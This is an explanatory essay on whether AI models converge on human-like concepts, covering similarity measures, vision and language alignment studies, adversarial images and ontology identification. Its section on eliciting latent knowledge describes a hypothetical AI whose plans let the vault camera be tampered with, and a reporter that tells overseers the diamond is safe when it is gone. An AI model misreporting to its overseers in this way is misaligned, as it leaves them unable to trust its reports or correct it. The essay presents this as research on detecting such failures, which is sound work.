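A network represents each item as a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To compare two networks, they give both the same items and compare the relations among the points in one network with those in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this measuring "the similarity of similarities". Researchers can't compare the lists number by number, because the fortieth number in one has no particular connection with the fortieth in the other.

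Some methods compare the overall geometry. Representational similarity analysis correlates the distances between all pairs of items. A very common alternative, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), also uses every pair but starts from similarities instead of distances. Other methods ignore distances and check only which items are close neighbors. The usual score is

S = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, N(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one network, and N′(i) is the corresponding set in the other network. A score of 1 means every item has the same k closest items in both networks.

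The two kinds of method can give opposite results. Suppose three networks each arrange five animals along a line, and k is 1, so only the nearest neighbor counts.

| Network | Positions on the line | Correlation of distances with A | Nearest neighbors shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wolf 0, dog 1, cat 3, trout 10, salmon 11 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| B | cat 0, dog 8, wolf 9, trout 12, salmon 13 | 0.14 | 5 of 5 |
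| C | wolf 0, cat 1, dog 3, trout 10, salmon 11 | 0.92 | 2 of 5 |

In network B, every animal has the same nearest neighbor as in A, but the cat is far from everything and the wolf is closer to the fish than to the cat. Network C only swaps the cat and the dog, which hardly affects the overall geometry but changes the nearest neighbor of all three mammals.

### Networks compared with one another

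In the mid-2010s, researchers began to find that different vision networks often represented the same things in similar ways. A few studies also found that stronger networks were more alike than weaker ones. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola at MIT proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which is that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world that produced their data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, the pictures and sentences that models train on are different shadows of the same world.

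Two models trained on the same data might agree only because both have learned its quirks, so Huh compared models trained on different kinds of data. He gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. According to Quanta Magazine, the two kinds of model arranged the items more similarly as the models became more powerful. Huh and his colleagues also argued that networks tend to find simple representations that fit their data, so larger ones should converge toward a smaller set of solutions, and eventually toward a single model of the world's statistics, according to Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality*.

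Part of the observed trend came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two effects that make large models look more alike than they are. The first comes from a network's width, the number of values it computes for each item. With thousands of values for each of about a thousand pictures, chance correlations lead CKA to give a positive score even to two sets of random numbers. The second comes from depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

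To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and then searched for the best match again. They did this many times and found the threshold, τ, that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

s′ = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, if the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

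Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh's comparison with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. There was little to correct in that score because, with ten neighbors per item, chance alone produces an overlap of only about 1 percent, however wide the networks are. They conclude that capable models converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

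*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbor score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduced a global score that ignores distances. It finds each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. In the example with five animals, network A's tree links the wolf to the dog, the dog to the cat, the cat to the trout and the trout to the salmon. Network B's tree shares three of these links but connects the fish through the wolf, and network C's tree shares two.

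Using the same 204 pairs of models, You and colleagues found that every pair shared more links than chance would produce, and that larger models generally shared more. They then gave each shared link a weight, w, that depends on how well its lengths in the two networks, d and d′, agree after rescaling:

w = exp(−|log d − log d′| / t)

A smaller t makes the rule stricter. If a link is 10 percent longer in one network than in the other, its weight is 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1 and almost zero when t is 0.01. At these three settings, the global score kept 83, 35 and 6 percent of its original value, and the neighbor score fell in almost the same way. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank. This suggests that as models become more capable, they agree more about which items belong together, but their agreement about how far apart the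 items are increases much less.

The spanning tree captures largely local structure. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of its links. That may be why the tree score and the neighbor score rank the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The few long links between large groups, such as the one from the cat to the trout, matter most for broad categories but have little influence on the score.

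Both studies used language models from older families such as BLOOM and LLaMA, so the results can't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models of 2026.

### Language models and English categories

Networks could agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from three classic psychology experiments, published in 1973, 1975 and 1978, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how well the clusters matched the human categories using *adjusted mutual information*, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical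 groupings.

All the models did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for a model's initial representations, before it takes account of context, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million adjustable numbers, reached 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn word representations from which words appear near each other, came close to the best layers of modern models, so much of the human grouping is present in simple statistics of text. But a score of 0.55 still leaves plenty of disagreement, and it doesn't show whether the models differ from people on borderline items or ordinary ones.

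The researchers could track one model, OLMo-7B, through training. The match between its categories and human ones rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. This early rise makes it more plausible that Olmo 2, a later model from the same family, had learned color categories well before it could name colors on request, although color is a different domain.

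The models did much worse on *typicality*, or how good an example of its category an item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was also closer to its representation of "bird". The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. Color words show the opposite pattern, since speakers agree more about the best examples than about the boundaries. The test may be too crude, because the closeness of "penguin" to "bird" could depend on how often writers mention that penguins are birds, and they may mention it because penguins are unusual.

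Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently models and people group the items. They gave each grouping a score, in which lower is better:

L = I(X;C) + β × distortion

The score combines the complexity of the grouping with its distortion, which is the average squared distance between an item and the center of its category. The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

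That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test used distances in the models' own representations, and k-means is designed to minimize this kind of distortion. People did not form their categories to be compact in a language model's representation, so the human categories were almost certain to score worse. A fairer test would also score both groupings in a space based on human judgments of similarity. Zaslavsky and colleagues did something similar for color, using a scale based on human vision, and found human categories close to optimal. The new result is good evidence that the models place items differently from people, but not that people are less efficient.

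### Vision models and human judgments of similarity

For pictures, researchers can measure more directly how similar people find different things. Typically, they show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out. A public data set called THINGS contains 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Most of its comparisons are among unrelated objects, so *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new set called Levels. It contains coarse comparisons among very different categories, fine comparisons within a category, and comparisons that test the boundary between classes. The table shows how often vision models chose the same odd one out as most people. Guessing would match people's choice 33 percent of the time.

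| Comparison | Ordinary models | After training on human similarity | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 82–94% for image classifiers and models that match images with text, 70% for a captioning model | Up to 93% | 89% |

The ordinary models did best at class boundaries and worst at coarse comparisons. One of them represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. So a network can separate the classes people teach it and still organize them differently than people would. People agreed on the boundary comparisons 89 percent of the time, so these were probably fairly clear cases, and the high scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on doubtful ones.

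To make models more human-like, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one large model to fit the THINGS choices, used it to generate judgments about ten million sets of three photographs, and then trained other models on those judgments. They adjusted the large model's representations only by an affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate, mix and shift them. The adjusted model predicted 61.7 percent of human choices, when the best possible score was about 66.7 percent. A simple rule could therefore recover much of human similarity from the model's representations, even though the original distances between them did not show it.

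After the training, the models resembled one another more and became better at ordinary tasks. When learning new classes from a single example each, they improved in 32 of 40 tests. This suggests that the human arrangement is useful to a network, although ordinary training had not produced it.

A method that needs fewer resources aligns networks' representations with human ones surprisingly well. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into very few classes. To make the classes, they took an existing network's representations of about a million photographs, found the direction in which these varied most, and split the photographs at the median. Each further direction doubled the number of classes, so three splits gave eight.

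A network trained on only eight classes matched the THINGS judgments better than a network of the same design trained on the usual 1,000, and the improvement held for 82 percent of the objects. The eight-class network also beat every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, and DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone. Networks trained on coarse classes with just 10,000 photographs still did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. But networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels had representations that matched brain activity poorly.

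These networks had the most human-like similarities although their training contained very little information about boundaries between everyday categories. Three splits are too few to separate wolves from dogs, cats from foxes and cups from bowls. A likely explanation is that most THINGS questions involve three unrelated objects, so broad distinctions such as animal, food or vehicle decide many of the answers. A network can score well on such a test and still separate cups from bowls differently than people do.

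Even a very large set of human choices may not reveal which network is most like people. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to human choices in the THINGS dataset. They used each fitted model to generate artificial answers as variable as those of real people, then fitted all 20 models to those answers. Even with millions of answers, the model that had generated them was the best fit less than 80 percent of the time. Fitting a model means reweighting and mixing its internal values, which can make the wrong model behave like the right one.

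This warning applies to any ranking of models that depends on such fitting. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used regression to predict brain activity from vision models' representations of the same pictures. They found that models that classify pictures better also agree more with one another and with the brain. In these models, nearby points also tend to vary in fewer independent directions. That fits the finding that networks converge mainly on which items are neighbors, but the regressions may make some models look more brain-like than they are. Mehta and Bonner's main comparison is safer because they correlated distances without fitting anything to the human data.

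### From neighborhoods to boundaries

In the example with five animals, each animal has the same nearest neighbor in network A as in network B. Suppose each network forms two categories by dividing the line at its widest gap. Network A separates the mammals from the fish. Network B puts the cat in one category and the dog, the wolf and both fish in the other. The normalized information distance between the two divisions is 0.82, although the neighbor score is perfect. Network C shares only two nearest neighbors with A but divides the animals the same way.

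Two systems can match on the full set of distances and still draw different boundaries. C's boundary matches A's only because both systems split at the widest gap. A system with the same distances as A might instead separate wolves and dogs from everything else, if canines mattered for its task.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to the claims about convergence. Suppose that seeing a dog produces a certain state in a mind or network, and that a horse in poor light sometimes produces it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case responding to the horse this way is a mistake. Or it might represent anything that is a dog or a dimly lit horse, in which case there is no mistake. A similarity score can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only which inputs produce similar activity. Landau and Keren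 recommend studying what the rest of the system does with the state. If a robot fetches a leash whenever the state occurs and later corrects itself when the animal turns out to be a horse, there is some reason to say that the state represents dogs.

Similarities do predict boundaries when they are combined with labeled examples. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. From the ratings they built a space with eight dimensions. They then used it in a standard theory of categorization, according to which people assign a new item to the category whose remembered examples it resembles most:

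P(J|i) ∝ (Σ s(i,j))^γ

Here s(i,j) is the similarity between the new rock i and an example j of category J. The number γ sets how strongly people favor the closest category. The full formula also allows for guesses.

The theory better predicted how people sorted 120 rocks into ten categories when it used similarity ratings that GPT-4o or Llama 4 gave in answer to prompts than when it used human ratings. One reason may be that the human ratings were noisy, since most pairs of rocks had only one or two. Geologists had defined the ten categories and the experimenters had taught them to people, so the similarities alone did not produce them. If people had learned a different grouping of the same rocks, the theory would have predicted different boundaries from the same similarities.

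Color was one of the weaker areas of agreement between GPT-4o and humans. After alignment with the human space, GPT-4o's dimensions had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings for lightness but only 0.32 for the red-green dimension. With ten dimensions instead of eight, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80. GPT-4o's ratings therefore did reflect differences in hue, but eight dimensions were too few to show them clearly.

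### Images chosen to fool a network

Tests on ordinary pictures can miss rare disagreements between a network and people, but an attacker can search for them. An *adversarial image* is a picture with small changes, usually too slight for people to notice, that make a network misclassify it. The attacker typically uses the network to find the pixel changes that most increase the score of a wrong class. The network can then label a photograph as a car even though it still looks like a dog to everyone.

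Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, argue that adversarial images exist because training never fully conveys how people classify. A network learns from static, labeled images, and its categories agree with human ones on nearly all the images that anyone thinks to test. They still differ on some images, and an attacker can search for those where the difference is large. The same kind of search could exploit any learned category that a system optimizes for, including one meant to capture what people value.

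An adversarial image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs, but it fools people much less. So networks can share a boundary, at least in some directions, that differs from the one people use. Greater similarity among networks therefore doesn't always mean that their concepts are getting closer to human ones.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring a classifier's judgments closer to human ones. They noted that people see an object as a stream of shifting and partly blurred images, whereas a classifier usually gets a single sharp one. So they gave the classifier several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast. They also combined predictions from several layers. When an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers mostly still responded as they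 would to a dog, so their representations still matched the human grouping.

The classifier was still right about 72 percent of the time on a task with ten classes, and 48 percent on one with a hundred, under a standard set of attacks that could change each color value by at most about 3 percent of its range. It had not been trained on adversarial images. Changes optimized to fool it tended to look like the target class instead of noise. If these results hold, the method moved the network's boundaries closer to human ones.

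But a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), disputes that the method is robust. Randomness and averaging can make a network's mistakes harder to find without removing them, and this method adds noise to each copy of the picture twice, at low resolution and again after enlarging it. Surviving a standard attack is therefore weak evidence that the boundaries have moved, and a stronger attack might still find the same disagreements with human judgment.

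### One world or the same authors

Networks might converge because they learn about the same world, or because people made nearly all their training data. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raises this problem in Quanta Magazine. The Wikipedia pictures and captions in Huh's experiment contain much the same information by design, while most of what we see is hard to put into words. People also choose what to photograph and which features to mention. If a vision model and a language model both place dogs near wolves, they may have learned this from the animals themselves or from how people photograph and describe them.

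The natural abstraction hypothesis and its weaker rival, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, both predict agreement among models trained on human data, so it is hard to choose between them by observing such agreement. Training on human data also complicates comparisons with people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 language models which of two objects was more similar to a third, 35,000 times each, and compared the results with human judgments from the THINGS dataset. Models with instruction tuning were clearly more human-like, while the number of parameters had little influence. Instruction tuning may make a model's similarities more human, or it may only help the model answer the question. Either way, the improvement came from extra training on how to respond to people,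 so it is poor evidence that capability alone leads to convergence.

The experiments with coarse classes have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In their main tests, Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from CLIP, which had learned from captions, or from AlexNet, which had learned from human labels. They also tried eight classes of their own, based on whether things are natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. These worked almost as well as the classes from CLIP. The trends were similar with classes from DINOv3, which had learned without captions or human labels, so neither seems to be essential. The photographs still came from ImageNet, which people had organized into 1,000 categories.

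The same networks matched activity in the visual cortex of two macaques at least as well as the 1,000-class network did. Macaques have no words, so language can't be the only source of the shared arrangement. But this is evidence of similarity, not of shared boundaries, and the color-matching experiments did not find shared boundaries in macaques.

Models of atoms and molecules avoid some of these problems because their data doesn't depend on captions or photographers' habits. According to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data*, MIT researchers compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins and found similar internal representations. Some models received molecules as strings of code and others as positions of atoms in space. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven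 models that represent the surroundings of atoms. Their representations shared an arrangement that preserved trends in the periodic table.

This is better evidence that the world itself can make networks converge. But scientists still chose which substances to include. Chemical elements also come in discrete kinds, unlike shades of blue, and distinguishing those kinds would help any system predict well.

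A more direct test would be to train vision models on recordings that no person had framed or described, such as footage from cameras on animals or randomly wandering robots. Researchers could then check whether these models' neighbors match those of language models more closely as both become more capable. If they did, photographers' choices and captions could not explain the convergence. Researchers would also need to compare how the models sort borderline cases, since a rising neighbor score would not show whether their concepts have the same boundaries.

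## If the concepts differ: reading what an AI knows

People question AI systems in human words. A system whose concepts have different boundaries from ours may still be able to answer correctly, depending on how its concepts overlap with ours.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Suppose someone asks a system whether a man is a child's father or uncle. He is equally likely to be the father, the father's older brother, the father's younger brother or the mother's brother, so the questioner starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the system keeps track only of its own categories, the uncertainty that remains once we know its category for the man is

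H(human | AI) = H(human, AI) − H(AI)

The first term on the right is for the two categories taken as a pair. An exact translation requires the result to be zero.

| The system's categories | Compared with "father" and "uncle" | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate category for each man, as in Hindi | Finer | 0 |
| One category for all four, as in Hawaiian | Coarser | 0.81 |
| Father and his brothers / mother's brother | Cross-cutting | 0.69 |

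Finer categories translate exactly into coarser ones, as when three kinship terms all become "uncle". Coarser or cross-cutting categories lack information the translation needs. Both Russian words for blue translate exactly into English "blue", but "blue" doesn't determine which Russian word to use. The boundary between Berinmo *nol* and *wor* runs through the English category "green", so neither word determines whether an English speaker would call a leaf green.

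A system can sometimes recover a missing distinction by combining categories. If it has one category for a child's father and his brothers and another for the child's parents, the father is the only man in both.

In the fourth kind of mismatch, the system tracks something we have no word for. Sometimes a phrase is enough, such as "relatives who share about a quarter of the child's DNA" for a category that includes both uncles and grandmothers. But if a camera separates two black paints by their infrared reflection, no combination of color words will describe the difference. People would have to learn the new concept, probably with an instrument.

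Even an exact translation can leave out important information. If a system at a chemical plant distinguishes two kinds of "stable" mixture, one of which will explode in an hour, the answer "stable" is correct but dangerous. To find out which kind it is, the questioner would have to know that the distinction exists.

### When a system replaces its own concepts

A system's new concepts may also fail to match its old ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model, a problem de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*.

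De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate each state of the new model, s, into a probability distribution, φ, over the states of the old one, t. The agent then values the new state at the average of the old values, U:

V(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U(t)

To find φ, a program searches for two translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The predictions include what the agent will observe and what will happen when it acts.

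In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The goal still applies because only the right end has value, and the new right end matches the old one.

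The translation would have been less clear for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second of the four squares, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the second square in the new model and about 0.5 to the middle square. The middle square lies across an old boundary, and whether half credit is right depends on why anyone wanted the agent there, which neither model includes. The translation also loses information. When the middle square is translated into the old model and back, the result is the middle square only 28 percent of the time.

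De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also needs both models as explicit lists of states, which a neural network doesn't provide.

### Finding the diamond

*Ontology identification* is the broader problem of linking a goal or a question to the right things in an unfamiliar or changing model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, introduces it with the example of a program meant to make as much diamond as possible. The programmers might define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But they may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the program represents it.

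Suppose the program can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. If it finds evidence of atomic nuclei, its simplest available explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the program's camera shows. The program would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. This example is deliberately unrealistic, but according to Arbital, a similar problem is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because a system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

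Finer categories guarantee an exact translation only for cases that people have already decided. Once the program can count neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, but the old concept of carbon doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Similarly, a system might distinguish a parent's brother from a parent's stepbrother, but English speakers may not agree on whether the stepbrother is an uncle.

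*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that ontology identification is a group of problems of varying difficulty, many of which involve changes in how finely a model divides the world. The difference between categories that subdivide human ones and categories that cut across them supports this view, because a method that only merges categories may be useless for the second kind.

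### Translating or imitating

Even if an exact translation exists, training may not produce a system that uses it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. The AI then carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

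Some of those plans might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The researchers therefore want to train a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal values and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

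Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator can find the diamond's position and report whether it is inside the vault. The predictor's categories are finer than the human ones in this case, so the translation can be exact. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage. If someone steals the diamond and leaves no visible trace, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

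Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would produce the translator, and then for a situation in which each method would fail:

- People could deliberately trick the camera and label those cases correctly. But the reporter could learn to imitate a better-informed person, and would still miss any tampering that no person could understand.
- AI assistants could help people understand more. But training a network may uncover some facts with far less computation than it would take to explain them to people.
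- People could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might not contain anything they recognize as a diamond or a robber.
- Training could favor simpler reporters, since the simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the simulator does not, so with a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler.

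They were more hopeful about favoring reporters that need less computation, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But they could not show that this would always be enough.

These failures are worst cases, so any of the methods might still work in practice. The problem is also narrower than the question of whether boundaries match, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases. A complete solution would reveal that the diamond was gone, but it might not reveal whether the system's concept of "damaged" ends where ours does. They were most worried about messy mismatches, in which a system's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 5 or 50 percent of the remaining difficulty.

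Two papers also leave the concept mismatch largely unresolved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem but assumes that the developers and the AI agree on which variables exist. Without that assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when the developers ask about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that has to state the hidden variables behind its predictions, while a separate part estimates how likely each statement is to be true. This would capture only what the system can put into words, so it may miss concepts that have no human name.

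If the diamond's presence were a natural latent of two things that both people and the predictor can forecast, the theorems on natural latents would guarantee that a direct translator exists. But they don't show how to find it, why training would produce it rather than the simulator, or whether the AI uses the concept when it chooses a plan. They also assume that people and the AI make the same predictions, which is least likely when the AI understands something people don't. Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist, and that people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

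### Searching networks for human concepts

Researchers often test whether a network contains a human concept by training a *probe*, a simple program that tries to predict the concept from the network's internal values. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play, so this is evidence that human concepts can arise without human data. But people designed chess, and AlphaZero and human players share the game's rules and goal, so the result fits both the natural and the convergent abstraction hypotheses.

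A probe can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* can suggest others. This second network rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each feature and try to name what those inputs have in common.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a human concept and a feature as sets of inputs, and measure the mismatch as the share of inputs that belong to one set but not the other. In their example, three features respond to every picture of a tiger, but one of them also responds to cars. Someone who checked only whether that feature responds to tigers would consider it a match, while someone who looked at everything it responds to would find a category with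 no English name. Several features together can match a human concept better than any one of them, just as two kin categories can together identify the father.

However, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a common type of sparse autoencoder, requiring several features to be active at once can isolate a concept only if nothing outside the concept lies between its members. Vivid colors, for example, form a ring on a color wheel with gray in the middle, so any combination of this kind that includes all the vivid colors also includes gray. A network that arranged colors this way would contain the information needed to tell vivid colors from gray, but combining features like this could not isolate "vivid".

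Changes in the active features can also be misleading. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes experiments that altered the meaning of texts in controlled ways and compared the active features before and after. The change in the set of features did not match how much the meaning had changed for people. The overlap between sets also matched human conceptual structure less closely than an ordinary similarity measure on the model's internal values did. Anyone who monitors a model through its list of features could therefore miss an important change or be alarmed by a trivial one.

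The relations between known concepts may reveal that one is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for cases where an unnamed concept connects the named ones in ways that can't be made consistent using the named concepts alone. They found such cases in models of language and images. When they added the missing concept to a simpler, interpretable model, the arrangement of concepts in that model became more like the larger model's. This could help people notice the fourth kind of mismatch, although they would still have to learn what the new concept means.

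### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess concepts that people lacked. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it rated worse. They then searched for directions in its internal values that separated the two, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

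They then filtered the candidates in two ways. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested whether that version improved on new ones. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

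Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
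| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying the concepts and 47 percent after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and would then retreat the bishop to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. After studying that concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

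The results suggest that experts can learn some machine concepts even if nobody can put them into words. But four players is a very small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, or that the first ones may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. The filtering also means the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

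Finding AlphaZero's move also doesn't show that a player shares its concept, since the player might choose the move for another reason. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that comes closer to checking whether the boundaries match, in which people predict whether a machine concept applies to new cases and researchers compare their answers with the machine's. For the grandmasters, that would mean judging which positions fit each concept, including borderline positions.

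People have also learned from game-playing programs without special teaching. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human Go players improved after seeing unconventional moves by AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program. Such learning is less evident in science. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but according to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. A Go player can try a new move and soon see what happens, but a biologist who gets a correct protein structure may learn nothing about how the program found it.

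### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. A familiar label such as "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that a network's concept is the same as the human one. A long description might avoid this, but it would be awkward to use and hard to combine with other words.

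Researchers can add a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent that word. To learn what Google's Gemma model treats as a good answer, they had it score its own answers and trained a new word to produce the kind it scored highly. When asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma gave answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not good" answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-scored answers, so using the new word exposed part of Gemma's standard that using "good" would not have.

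Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). The words produced on average 92 percent of the intended change in Gemma's answers. The researchers then asked Gemma to describe each word and used the description in its place, which produced 83 percent of the change. The best single-word synonym that Gemma offered produced only 39 percent.

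A description can work without being accurate. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as referring to incomplete or incoherent ones, which is a different category. Yet descriptions like this led to wrong answers even more reliably than the new word did. For one-sentence answers, Gemma offered the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. But a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be brief, so a test with people is needed to establish that only machines interpret the word this way.

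### Will stronger models keep human concepts?

One reason for optimism is that models are trained to predict what people write, and learning any distinction that affects people's choice of words helps them do that. The best models' English color names and their correct use of many Hindi kin terms are evidence that they learn such distinctions. According to AISafety.info, an educational project about AI risk, there would be no fundamental barrier to interpreting even a superintelligence if it reliably used roughly human concepts. The project acknowledges that there are no data on systems that surpass people in general ability.

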